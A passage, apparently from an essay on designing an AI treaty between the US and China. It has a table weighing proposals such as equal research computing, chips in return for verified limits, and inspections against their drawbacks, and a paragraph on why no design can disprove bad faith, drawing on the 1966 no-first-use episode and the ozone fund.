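| Equal total of research computing | Yes | Most fully | The leader may refuse |
| Expiry unless all major parties renew | No | Only their permanence | The leader's chips |
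| Older models and shared safety research | No | Slightly | Dependence on the leader |
| Chips in return for verified limits | Yes, if it ends licensing by country | Partly, for chips | Nobody can recall the chips |
| Same unexplained amount for each side | Yes | For inspection | Espionage |
| Joint drafting and a double majority | Yes | No | Deadlock |
| Same duties for American companies | Yes | No | Secret government sites |

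No treaty design can answer the charge that Americans propose limits for a false reason. A treaty can make the leader give something up first, and inspectors can confirm this, but that doesn't establish why the leader signed. Someone convinced of bad faith can treat any concession as a trick, as the *People's Daily* did in 1966 when the Americans suggested a no-first-use pledge. Chinese officials did not fully trust the donors to the ozone fund either, and worried that the money would stop once interest faded. China still joined the ozone treaty, which let it suspend proceedings against itself by complaining that the money had not come.
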